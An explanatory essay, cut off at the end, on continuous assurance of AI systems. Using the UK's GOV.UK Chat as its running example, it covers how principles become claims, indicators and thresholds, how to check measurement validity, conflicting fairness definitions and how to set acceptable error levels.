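# Continuous AI assurance: from responsible AI principles to measured properties of working systems

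## What continuous assurance of an AI system means

Continuous assurance means stating what an AI system must do, gathering evidence that the system does it, and renewing that evidence for as long as the system is in use. It responds to a weakness in "responsible AI" policies. Many of these policies consist of *principles*, which are broad commitments to values such as fairness, safety or transparency. The principles do not specify how to check whether a system meets them.

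The Government Digital Service (2026), the unit behind the UK government's website, launched the chatbot GOV.UK Chat in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. People ask it about tax, benefits or visas in everyday language, and it answers from about 80,000 pages of official guidance. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official transparency record for the tool, lists the Director of Products and Services as the service's owner. If a minister told the director that the service "must be reliable and fair", the director would have nothing to check, because the chatbot could pass on one reading of either word and fail on another. "Reliable" might mean that the service stays online, that it gives the same answer to the same question twice, or that its answers are right. "Fair" might mean equal accuracy for pensioners and students, or for fluent and less fluent writers of English.

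### The basic terms

A *system* is a model together with its prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, safeguards, users and setting. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the parts of GOV.UK Chat. A search step finds passages of guidance that match the question in meaning. A router separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that the guidance can answer. A language model from Anthropic writes the reply, under standing instructions to rely only on GOV.UK guidance. One safeguard blocks unsuitable questions before they reach the model, and another checks the reply.

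A *claim* is a statement about one system that evidence can support or refute, such as "At least 90% of GOV.UK Chat's answers to questions within its scope are accurate." "GOV.UK Chat is reliable" is too vague to count. The *indicator* is the quantity measured to check the claim, here the share of answers that assessors rate accurate. The *threshold* is the value the indicator must reach for the system to go into service or stay there, here 90%.

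That claim and its threshold are hypothetical, but the indicator is real. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that it rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so an answer that deals with half of a question can count as a failure. The account gives no minimum score that the service had to reach before opening. Fairness is less developed as a measure, because none of the team's six criteria (groundedness in the guidance, relevance, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability and reputational safety) compares one group of users with another.

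*Evidence* is a test result, monitoring record or document that bears on a claim and is tied to a date and a version of the system. *Assurance* is gathering, judging and communicating evidence so that others can have justified confidence in the system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance more briefly as "measuring, evaluating and communicating" and traces the word to accountancy.

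How much confidence the 90% justifies depends on who is asking, and a taxpayer needs to know how accurate the chatbot is on tax. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a small test by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British tax charity initiative. LITRG staff asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot said no tax would arise, but tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, which can produce a tax bill. LITRG found lower accuracy on tax than the official figure, though it cautioned that its sample was much smaller. Both results can be true, because a 90% average allows one wrong answer in ten, and those wrong answers may cluster in tax.

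### Audit, certification and impact assessment

Several related activities produce evidence that assurance can use, and people often use their names interchangeably. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish assurance from *audit*. An audit examines what a system produces, usually after deployment, to find failures to comply. Assurance also covers how people built and run the system, continues throughout the system's life, and aims at improvement. On this view, an audit is one large element of assurance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is partly a choice of vocabulary, since some earlier researchers used "audit" for the same kind of end-to-end work.

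*Certification*, by contrast, covers the organisation. Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution told a conference that his organisation tests products and certifies organisations, according to *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). A certificate under ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, would therefore attest to how the Government Digital Service runs its AI work, but not to whether the chatbot answers questions about capital gains tax correctly.

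In the UK government's guide, an *impact assessment* is meant to anticipate wider effects on matters such as equality, human rights or the environment. For GOV.UK Chat, it might identify the danger that people act on a confident first sentence and skip the caveats below it, but somebody would still have to find out how often that happens.

### Why evidence about the model does not settle questions about the system

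Suppliers of language models publish test scores, but these cannot replace measurement in the setting where an organisation will use the model. At the ICAEW conference, Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute described the evaluations in OpenAI's published system cards as useful first steps, but very generic.

The chatbot can mislead a user even when its model summarises a passage faithfully, if the search step supplied the wrong passage. The model can also receive the right passage but omit a condition, and the safeguard after it may or may not catch the omission. We can't tell from LITRG's question about the house which of these happened. A high score for the model on someone else's benchmark would not have ruled any of them out.

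Safeguards can also change the consequences of an error while the model stays exactly as it was. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for linking evidence to deployment decisions, breaks expected loss into three factors:

*expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm*

In an invented example, an AI agent fails in 4% of sessions. With nothing to contain the failures, 80% of them cause harm with an average severity of 60 units, so the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.80 × 60 = 1.92 units per session. Adding an independent limit check on the server cuts the share of failures that cause harm to 1%. The average severity of the remaining harms rises to 70 units, but the expected loss falls almost seventyfold, to 0.04 × 0.01 × 70 = 0.028 units per session. The failure rate has not changed, and a test of the model alone would give the same result for both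 versions. The numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, and the formula leaves out harm from misuse and harm from a system that works as intended.

Because an AI system depends on other parts, it can also deteriorate when its owner has changed nothing. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for business systems, gives the example of a provider quietly updating the underlying model, so that a system that passes its tests today may fail them tomorrow. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, add other causes, including out-of-date search indexes, altered connections to other software and expired permissions. They describe an AI agent that staff built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. The agent had begun to handle sensitive work, but when somebody asked how the company would notice if it stopped working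 correctly, and who would receive the alert, nobody could answer.

### Where the idea came from

Accountants faced a version of this problem decades earlier. Auditors traditionally examined records periodically, for example once a month, after the business had taken place. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) recounts that Groomer and Murthy introduced continuous auditing in 1989, and that Vasarhelyi and Halper applied a monitoring layer for auditors in 1991. By 1999 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had a definition, under which auditors report on events as they happen or shortly afterwards.

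Software engineers adopted a similar practice for their own reasons. In *continuous integration*, team members combine their work often, usually at least daily, and an automated build with tests checks each combination, as Fowler explains in *Continuous Integration*. The Agile Alliance's *Agile Glossary* records that the phrase was in use by 1993 and that the practice was a core part of Extreme Programming by 1998. It appeals to engineers because they can find an error within a day or so of the change that caused it.

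Both lines reached AI in 2022. Minkkinen and colleagues proposed a near-real-time tool that automatically audits an AI system against norms and standards. They left "principles" out of their definition because a principle can't be audited continuously until someone turns it into a norm or standard. They reviewed existing tools and frameworks for auditing AI and found few directly suitable. In the same month, Laplante and Kuhn (2022), in *AI Assurance for the Public*, proposed to "trust but verify continuously", with assurance activities continuing after delivery.

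*Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) gave continuous assurance of AI a definition and an engineering routine, though others had already applied the idea to AI. It defines continuous assurance as "continuous verification and validation of system governance requirements". A team following this routine writes each requirement as a dataset plus an automatic evaluation. For fairness, for instance, the evaluation checks that error rates are statistically equivalent across demographic groups. The team runs the evaluations after every modification and records which training data produced each version of the model. After release, it monitors for inputs unlike those in its tests and adds real incidents to the test data.

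One of their examples uses two fictitious companies to show the benefit of automation. A new version of a model performs better on its main task but worse in noisy conditions. One company runs the full set of tests automatically and finds the decline. At the other, staff skip the noise test because it takes extra effort and the previous version passed it. The paper also discusses real failures, such as an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down women's applications, but it does not measure whether its routine makes releases faster and safer, as it claims. McGregor and Hostetler go too far when they write that a system not governed with data "is one that is not governed". The GOV.UK Chat team found problems by having experts read conversations, before anyone had a dataset for those problems.

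Later definitions differ mainly in what has to stay true. For Levy and Berger, continuous assurance is a recurring check of *operational readiness*: the sources are reachable, the tools work, the output has the required form, and the agent has an owner. They say they do not try to prove that every answer is correct. Their prototype reached the expected finding in six scenarios that they had written themselves. A chatbot could pass this check and still give the wrong answer about the house. McGregor and Hostetler's approach would catch that error if the test data contained a question of that kind.

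Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding standard in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. They want the whole argument for a system's safety to stay current through design, operation and later updates. Their software rebuilds the argument whenever a formal specification or its verification result changes, and they demonstrate it on a nuclear inspection robot. Rules for a robot's movements are far easier to specify formally than a helpful answer about childcare, so the approach probably applies more easily to the chatbot's permissions and filters than to its prose.

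### What "continuous" requires

A sensible rule, from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), is to check each claim at a pace that matches how quickly the things behind it change. Expert review of a thousand answers is slow and costly, and repeating it the next day on an unchanged system would add little. Levy and Berger point out that frequent automatic checks help people notice faults sooner, but raise costs and produce more false alarms and other noise. Srivastava explicitly rejects the idea that every test must run all the time. *AI Assurance* comes close to that idea when it says evaluation "must run continuously", but it is arguing against relying on a single test before release.

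Srivastava distinguishes four recurring activities. The first three columns of the table condense that scheme, and the last applies it to GOV.UK Chat.

| Activity | Timing | Question it can answer | Example for GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | At the end of a set period | Are the evidence and the permission to operate still current? | The owner checks whether the 90% figure still describes the version in use |
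| Monitoring | From continuous to monthly | Has an indicator crossed its threshold? | Automatic checks flag doubtful answers for staff to read |
| Deliberate challenge | From monthly to yearly | Do the safeguards and monitors still work when something goes wrong? | Testers try to trick the chatbot and plant errors that the monitor should catch |
| Reassessment after a change | After an update, an incident or a wider use | Does this particular evidence still hold? | Staff repeat the accuracy tests after a move to a new Anthropic model |

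People most easily confuse monitoring with challenge. During the two pilots, the Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and reports that the safeguards stopped them all. That is encouraging, but the count includes only attempts that users happened to make and the team recognised. Deliberate challenge fills some of that gap, because the testers know what they tried. The Government Digital Service also arranged attack exercises involving the government's AI Security Institute.

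How often each activity should happen is still a matter of judgment. For systems with the most serious consequences, Srivastava suggests daily signal checks, monthly retests of safeguards and permission to operate that lapses after 90 days. For those with the least serious, the suggestion is monthly checks, yearly retests and permission that lapses after 365 days. These intervals are illustrative defaults that are not based on data, and nobody has yet validated the method in practice. Reassessment has no fixed interval because it depends on rules that specify which evidence expires when a given part of the system changes.

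### The loop

The process runs from principle to claim, indicator, threshold, test, monitoring, change and decision, and then back to the claim. For GOV.UK Chat, the principle might be reliability. One claim derived from it could be that answers about tax are accurate, though that derivation needs its own argument. The indicator would be the share of tax answers that are accurate. The owner sets a threshold before anyone sees the results, and a test shows whether the chatbot meets it. Once the service is open, monitoring tracks the same indicator in real conversations. Then something changes, such as when a Budget alters the tax rules, Anthropic releases a new model, or an outside group finds a wrong answer about a gifted house. The owner must decide whether to keep the service as it is, stop it from answering some tax questions, repair it or withdraw it. Whatever the owner decides, the question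 about the house should be included in the next test.

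## Turning a principle into something measurable

To turn the principle that GOV.UK Chat should be reliable into a claim about accurate tax answers, somebody has to choose one meaning of "reliable" and then define an accurate answer. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) divide this process into four levels taken from the social sciences. The *background concept* is the range of meanings people attach to a word such as "reliable". The *systematised concept* is the definition a team chooses. The *measurement instrument* is the test that applies the definition, and the *measurements* are its results for individual cases. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers and practitioners tend to go straight from the background concept to the test without first choosing a definition.

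*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 published language model benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness", and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure. A team that uses one of these benchmarks also adopts its definition, which may not suit the team's own system.

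### From a principle to an indicator

The first step is to identify the people the system could harm. techUK's *Ethics in Action* (2024), a guide from a British technology trade body, describes how the IT company Kainos did this for the UK's Defence AI Centre. In workshops guided by a data ethicist, project teams listed benefits, harms and possible remedies, including what might happen if someone used the system outside its intended setting. The results typically fed into test plans, and the teams returned to the exercise as the project changed. The case study does not report whether the workshops prevented any harm.

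A woman asking GOV.UK Chat about child maintenance might type in her former partner's name and address. A leak could hurt both of them, even though he never used the service. An unreliable answer could hurt someone like the owner of the gifted house, who trusts it and later receives a tax bill.

The next step is to write a claim, which is a statement of what this system must do for those people. For privacy, the claim might be that the chatbot's replies do not disclose personal data about private individuals. For reliability, it might be that the chatbot's answers about tax contain the points an expert would include and nothing that official guidance does not support. Both examples are invented and deliberately narrow. The privacy claim does not cover what happens to stored conversations, which would need a separate claim.

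Nobody can observe privacy or reliability directly, so the team next looks for something in the system's behaviour that a tester can see. For privacy, *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* gives the example of personal data in a system's output. A tester can read a reply and record whether it contains a private person's address. Resaro, which sells AI testing, led the paper and worked on it with Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. For reliability, a tester can look at each factual statement in an answer, once somebody has split the answer into separate statements.

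An indicator turns that feature into a quantity, which means deciding what to count and what to divide it by. Privacy needs at least two indicators: the share of ordinary replies that contain a private person's data, and the share of deliberate attempts to extract such data that succeed. Three leaks in 10,000 ordinary replies is 0.03%, while three in 100 attacks is 3%, and neither figure can replace the other.

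The number of test cases also matters. If testers read 300 replies and find no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. That would mean about 10,000 leaks in a million replies. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

For reliability, Partnership on AI and Resaro define two shares:

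*correctness = statements in the reference answer that also appear in the response ÷ all statements in the reference answer*

*faithfulness = statements in the response that the retrieved sources support ÷ all statements in the response*

Suppose the reference answer about the gifted house makes four statements, which are that the gift counts as a disposal, its value is the market value, tax may be due on the gain, and the giver may have to report it. The chatbot makes three statements, all taken from a page about gifts between spouses, and only one matches the reference answer. Its correctness is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, and its faithfulness is 3 ÷ 3, or 100%. The faithfulness score alone would not show that the search step found the wrong page. Resaro reports a similar pattern, high faithfulness with poor retrieval, in a legal research tool.

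"Correctness" is a slightly misleading name for a measure of completeness. An answer that makes all four expected statements and adds a false fifth still scores 100% on correctness, and only its faithfulness score would fall. Both scores also give every statement equal weight, so failing to mention that tax may be due lowers the correctness score only as much as failing to mention how to report it.

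### Checking that the indicator measures the right thing

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the idea behind it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates a lack of it with models that some US healthcare programmes use to choose patients for extra care. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and assumed that these would be the patients with the greatest costs. But people with poor access to care incur lower costs than others who are equally ill. In one model studied, only 18% of the patients chosen were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health. A model like this can predict costs very well and still fail to identify the patients with the greatest needs.

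Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The table applies each aspect to a GOV.UK Chat indicator, the share of replies that contain a private person's data.

| Aspect | What it asks | Personal data in replies |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A rate of 40% would suggest a faulty detector |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | It ignores stored conversations |
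| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same idea? | Expert readers and the detector should mostly flag the same replies |
| Discriminant validity | Does it accidentally pick up something else? | A detector that flags every phone number would count tax helplines |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Versions that leak more in tests should attract more privacy complaints |
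| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already expect about the subject? | Leaks should rise when users type in more personal details |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure? | Staff might cut leaks by refusing every question that names a person |

Predictive validity looks like the weakest point in practice. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers and found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or a dataset, to harm that users experienced. One well-known score, for instance, counts how often a model produces offensive text but does not measure how that text affects readers. Rismani and colleagues recommend measuring a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm, separately from the harm itself. On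 that view, personal data in a reply is a hazard, and the harm is what the former partner experienced when his address was exposed.

An indicator also has to give roughly the same result when what it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A model that inferred his effectiveness from pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the measure was probably at fault. If GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score moved by four points whenever assessors repeated the test on an unchanged version, a fall of three points after an update would be little evidence that the update had made it less accurate.

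Teams increasingly use a language model to do the assessors' work, for example by splitting an answer into statements and checking each one against the sources. This *automated judge* becomes part of the measuring instrument, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same ideas of validity and reliability to it. The judge's errors may be random or systematic. A longer test averages out random errors, but if the judge consistently scores confident-sounding answers too high, the overall result will be just as inflated with 10,000 questions as with 1,000.

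### Three definitions of fairness, and why they conflict

A team cannot put off choosing a definition of fairness, because several reasonable definitions contradict one another. For example, a model like the one Amsterdam piloted flags benefit applications for staff to investigate when it predicts a serious error. *Equal selection rates* means that the model flags the same share of applications from each group. *Equal error rates* means that, in every group, it wrongly flags the same share of correct applications and misses the same share of faulty ones. *Equal predictive value* means that the same share of flags is right in every group.

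In this invented example, each group has 1,000 applicants. The *base rate*, the share of applications that actually contain an error, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 500 | 200 |
| Flags on applications with an error | 400 | 160 |
| Flags on applications without an error | 100 | 40 |
| Selection rate: share of all applications that the model flags | 50% | 20% |
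| Sensitivity: share of faulty applications that the model flags | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate: share of correct applications that the model flags | 20% | 5% |

A flagged application is equally likely to contain an error in either group, and the model finds the same share of errors in both. Yet an applicant in group A who filled in the form correctly is four times as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

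This gap is a matter of arithmetic. The base rate multiplied by the sensitivity gives the share of the group that the model flags rightly. The PPV then determines how many wrong flags come with them, which at 80% is one for every four right ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of correct applications gives the false positive rate:

*false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity*

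Here *p* is the base rate. The result is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this relation to show that when base rates differ between groups, a model with equal predictive value for each group cannot also have equal error rates. This would not apply to a model that never raised a false flag, but real models make mistakes.

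Improving one measure can make another worse. If both false positive rates were cut to 5% and the PPV stayed at 80%, the model would catch only 20% of the errors in group A, compared with 80% in group B. If the model instead flagged 20% of each group, it could find at most 200 of group A's 500 faulty applications, a sensitivity of 40%.

The same arithmetic explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that the label was correct about equally often for both groups. Both findings were true. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal sensitivity, those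 base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also labelled a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders as high-risk.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) gives a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no labels. If a given score means the same probability of reoffending in both groups, then the groups generally cannot have the same average score both among people who reoffend and among people who don't.

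Even the base rates depend on how reoffending is measured. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so its figures include false arrests and miss crimes that led to no arrest, as Jacobs and Wallach point out. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, predictions that share that bias will look accurate when compared with arrests.

### Who chooses, and on what grounds

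Mathematics can show the trade-offs each definition of fairness involves, but not which trade-offs to accept. Chouldechova insists that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between definitions means choosing between values, and that technical language hides this choice from the people it will affect most. The decision should therefore be made by an accountable person at the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use. That person should hear from the affected groups first, stay within the law and write down the reasons. Data scientists can supply the table of consequences, but they have no special authority to choose the definition.

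The choice of fairness measure depends heavily on what a flag does to people. If an investigation delays payment by eight weeks, Chouldechova's method multiplies that delay by the difference in false positive rates, so group A's error-free applicants wait an average of 8 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.2 weeks longer than the other group's. That is a strong reason to care about equal error rates. If a flag instead led to a phone call from an adviser who helped correct the form, a false flag would do the applicant little harm, and it would matter more that the model found the same share of people who needed help in each group. Equal selection rates suit settings such as hiring or university admissions, where the law may require similar proportions, but Chouldechova finds them hard to justify for predicting crime. Equal predictive value deserves less weight where the recorded outcomes are suspect.

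Rismani and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. If the favourable outcome in the benefits example is to avoid investigation, 50% of group A and 80% of group B get it. The ratio is 62.5%, so the model fails. The rule depends only on selection rates, so anyone who applies it has already chosen a definition of fairness.

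GOV.UK Chat does not select anybody, so fairness there needs a different definition, such as equal accuracy for fluent and less fluent writers of English. Testers could write every tax question twice, once in each style, and compare how accurate the answers are. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* warns that generated answers depend on context and that small changes in a prompt can alter them, so each question would need several versions.

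The paper, published in 2025, also lists feasibility as a mark of a good measure. This test does well there because it needs no data about users' backgrounds. Its weakness is content validity, because a rewritten question captures only the style of people who are still learning English, and they may also ask about different subjects.

### Three ways to organise the work

A team with a list of principles needs a method for working through them. In *AI and Ethics*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) at Australia's national science agency use *requirements engineering*, the part of software engineering that establishes what a system must do, to sort the Australian government's eight principles by type. They treat fairness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety as software qualities, which engineers can design for and often test. Transparency, contestability and accountability become governance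 functions, such as an explanation, a route of appeal or a named person who answers for the results. Human wellbeing and human-centred values become functional requirements, things the system should deliver.

Sorting the principles this way helps a team see what kind of evidence to look for, but some principles fit badly. Earlier, the same chapter groups wellbeing with the software qualities. Zhu and colleagues applied their approach in hindsight to a model that predicts crop yields from satellite images and farmers' data. Privacy had led to a concrete design that kept the raw data on a local server, but the project had only high-level goals for wellbeing and no metrics.

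*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) begins instead with the *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a top-level claim to smaller claims and their evidence. Safety engineers already use such arguments, and Britain's offshore industry formally adopted them after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. In an *ethics assurance case*, the top-level claim is that using a system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues take this to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it.

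The team records who benefits from the system, who bears its risks, and whose control over their own lives it limits. It then looks for unacceptable combinations, such as a group that bears risk without benefiting, and asks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups propose changes until everyone can accept the result. For an imaginary robo-taxi service, the changes might include retraining for human taxi drivers and public data on air quality. Unlike a list of requirements, the method gives people a way to debate trade-offs. Its main practical limitation, as Porter and colleagues acknowledge, is that they have not yet defined how to measure many of the benefits, risks and constraints.

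Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, tried the method on Dora, an automated assistant that telephones NHS patients, for instance after cataract surgery. Over four workshops, they found that existing safeguards dealt more fully with risks to patients, hospitals and the developer than with risks to clinicians. A clinician might be blamed for a system that somebody else had chosen and that was hard to interrupt once its calls had begun, a risk that no accuracy test would have revealed. But the findings were interim, and three of the six authors worked for Ufonia, which makes Dora. The workshops had also not yet included a wider range of affected people, which matters because the method depends on what those people could reasonably reject.

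Partnership on AI and Resaro propose the AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI). Its eight design principles require indicators that suit the use case, draw on standard catalogues of tasks where possible, and correspond to automated tests. The indicators should measure separate things, use a scale instead of a simple pass or fail, and make sense to people without technical training. There should be about fifteen indicators, and they should fit existing governance frameworks. Each indicator receives a grade from A to E. The index gives no total score, so a good result for security cannot hide a poor one for accuracy.

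A minister could read fifteen grades far more easily than an assurance case. However, it is difficult to keep the indicators separate, as the method requires. If a model started inventing facts, for example, its correctness and faithfulness grades would probably both fall. The need for automated tests also favours principles that software can check. The boundary between two grades depends on a judgement about what is good enough, which readers can't see from the letter alone. Resaro has a commercial interest in the method, and the applications in the paper are Resaro's own. Work is under way to make ASQI a standard at ETSI, a European standards body.

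None of these works tests its method against the others, so any preference between them rests on argument. For GOV.UK Chat, the index would suit measuring accuracy and leaks of personal data. It would help little in deciding whether better service for most people justifies worse answers for a few, but an ethics assurance case would help with that.

### Principles that resist measurement

Researchers have concentrated on measuring a few principles. Of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected, 46.4% concern fairness, 21.1% transparency, 14.2% privacy and 10.6% trust. The other seven principles, including dignity, solidarity and beneficence (doing good), share about 10%. The main search ended in August 2023, so the figures reflect little of the newer work on chatbots. A principle with few measures may still be measurable. Sustainability is one of these seven, yet researchers can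 express energy use and emissions in numbers, and most of its measures cover the full system.

Human wellbeing is harder to measure because someone would have to estimate how users' lives would have gone without GOV.UK Chat to show that the chatbot improves it. They would then have to weigh a few minutes saved for thousands of people against a ruinous tax mistake for one. A satisfaction survey would be much easier, but it would measure users' satisfaction rather than their wellbeing. Zhu and colleagues admit that it is hard to justify concluding that a system adequately fulfils the principles of wellbeing and human-centred values.

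Contestability requires a timely way to challenge a system's use or output. A team can easily count appeals, but it cannot tell from the count alone whether a low number is good. Few appeals might mean that people are content, or that they do not know they can appeal. If half of all appeals succeed, the appeal process may be working well, or the original decisions may be poor.

When a principle is hard to quantify, Zhu and colleagues advise teams to rely more on *process evidence*, which shows how people built and run a system, such as records of consultations and decisions by an ethics board. Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice* describes a catalogue of 48 controls linked to principles, including a kill switch for AI agents and an audit trail of human interventions. Such a catalogue helps an organisation see which safeguards it lacks, but listing a kill switch does not show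 that the switch works.

Process evidence can replace measurement more fully for some principles than for others. Contestability is largely about procedure. If people know how to appeal, and someone with the power to change the outcome replies in time, the organisation has done most of what contestability requires. Privacy and accuracy concern outcomes, and even a careful privacy policy cannot show that a system's replies contain no home addresses. Consultation records can show that the team asked the right people about wellbeing, but not that anyone's life improved.

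Procedures can also have less effect than they appear to. In the crop-yield project, farmers could withdraw at any time and have their data deleted, but the model already trained on that data would not change immediately.

### Gaming and the loss of judgement

Critics of ethical metrics worry that people may stop thinking about ethics once they have a number for it, and that they may then manipulate the number. The second worry is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure becomes a poor guide when people treat it as a target. Jacobs and Wallach describe how US school districts used pupils' test scores to judge teachers, which led schools to manipulate their scores and encouraged teachers to "teach to the test". Staff at GOV.UK Chat could likewise raise its faithfulness score by making it copy out paragraphs of guidance, whether or not they are relevant.

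One defence is to pair indicators so that gaming one worsens the other. Copying irrelevant paragraphs would lower the correctness score, and refusing every question that names a person would reduce the share of legitimate questions that the chatbot answers. Testers can also write new questions, since the old ones may be in a model's training data. These defences make gaming harder but don't end it. Partnership on AI and Resaro invoke Goodhart's law against public benchmarks, but it also applies to their own index, because every supplier will have the same target if ASQI becomes a standard with widely known tests.

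A policy that states only that "the system must be fair" hides a judgement, the choice between equal error rates and equal predictive value. If the definition and the reasons for it are written down, an applicant in group A can dispute them. Jacobs and Wallach object to value judgements disguised as mathematics, but they recommend stating and testing the assumptions behind a measure, not giving up measurement. Porter and colleagues want their template to provoke deliberation and warn against using it as a checklist, though a hurried team could fill in its tables without much thought.

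Jacobs and Wallach would still reject a measurement in any setting where its consequences compromise the values people want to uphold. If staff could lower GOV.UK Chat's leak rate only by turning away parents who need help with child maintenance, the leak rate would be the wrong target for that part of the service.

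## Deciding how good is good enough

GOV.UK Chat answered 90% of its test questions accurately, but somebody still has to decide whether 90% is enough. They can consider the law, the performance of whatever the system replaces, the consequences of each kind of error and the views of affected people. These considerations may support different thresholds.

### Where thresholds come from

The law can set a numerical limit on how often a system may fail. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), US aviation guidance from 1988 holds that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI law rarely sets such limits. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in recruitment or policing, to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the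 text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives no values. Providers must also reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". They judge this themselves, though the German technology association VDE points out that a system with an unacceptable overall risk may not go on the market. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

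Where the law sets no required level of performance, a team can start by comparing the system with the people or process it would replace. Partnership on AI and Resaro describe a tool that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists see abnormal ones sooner. Resaro compared the tool's accuracy with that of a practising radiologist. For GOV.UK Chat, a fair baseline would probably be what people find when they search the guidance themselves or ring a helpline. Matching the old process is a weak standard if that process was bad, and an average can hide a change in who is harmed by the errors.

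The X-ray tool also shows why the harm from each kind of error matters. A missed abnormality may delay treatment, while a false alarm mostly takes up a radiologist's time, so a tool with good overall accuracy could still miss too many patients. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to the release decision. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a safe one, the owner should release it only when the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower.

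Finding out what affected people accept is harder. Home Office research in 2025 found that 64% of the public supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it, according to the UK Parliament's research office, POST. Those figures don't show what rate of false matches the public would tolerate, and the views of a minority that bears most of the errors have little effect on them. A deployer needs to ask people in that minority about specific consequences, such as how many wrongful police visits would be too many.

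### Why one good score cannot make up for a bad one

British police use facial recognition to compare images of suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm. When the right person was in the database, the search returned a match more than 99% of the time, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The technology news site DIGIT reports that the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

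The algorithm avoided a false match for a Black person in 94.5% of cases. Averaging this with the 99% gives almost 97%, which looks excellent, but the algorithm's ability to find guilty people does not help an innocent person it wrongly proposes as a suspect. The AI Act similarly requires the risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the overall risk.

Separate thresholds make it more likely that a sound system will fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of narrowly failing each of fifteen independent tests, it will fail at least one 54% of the time. A team should therefore reserve compulsory thresholds for indicators tied to serious harm, and treat failures on the rest as reasons to investigate.

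### Working back from the consequences

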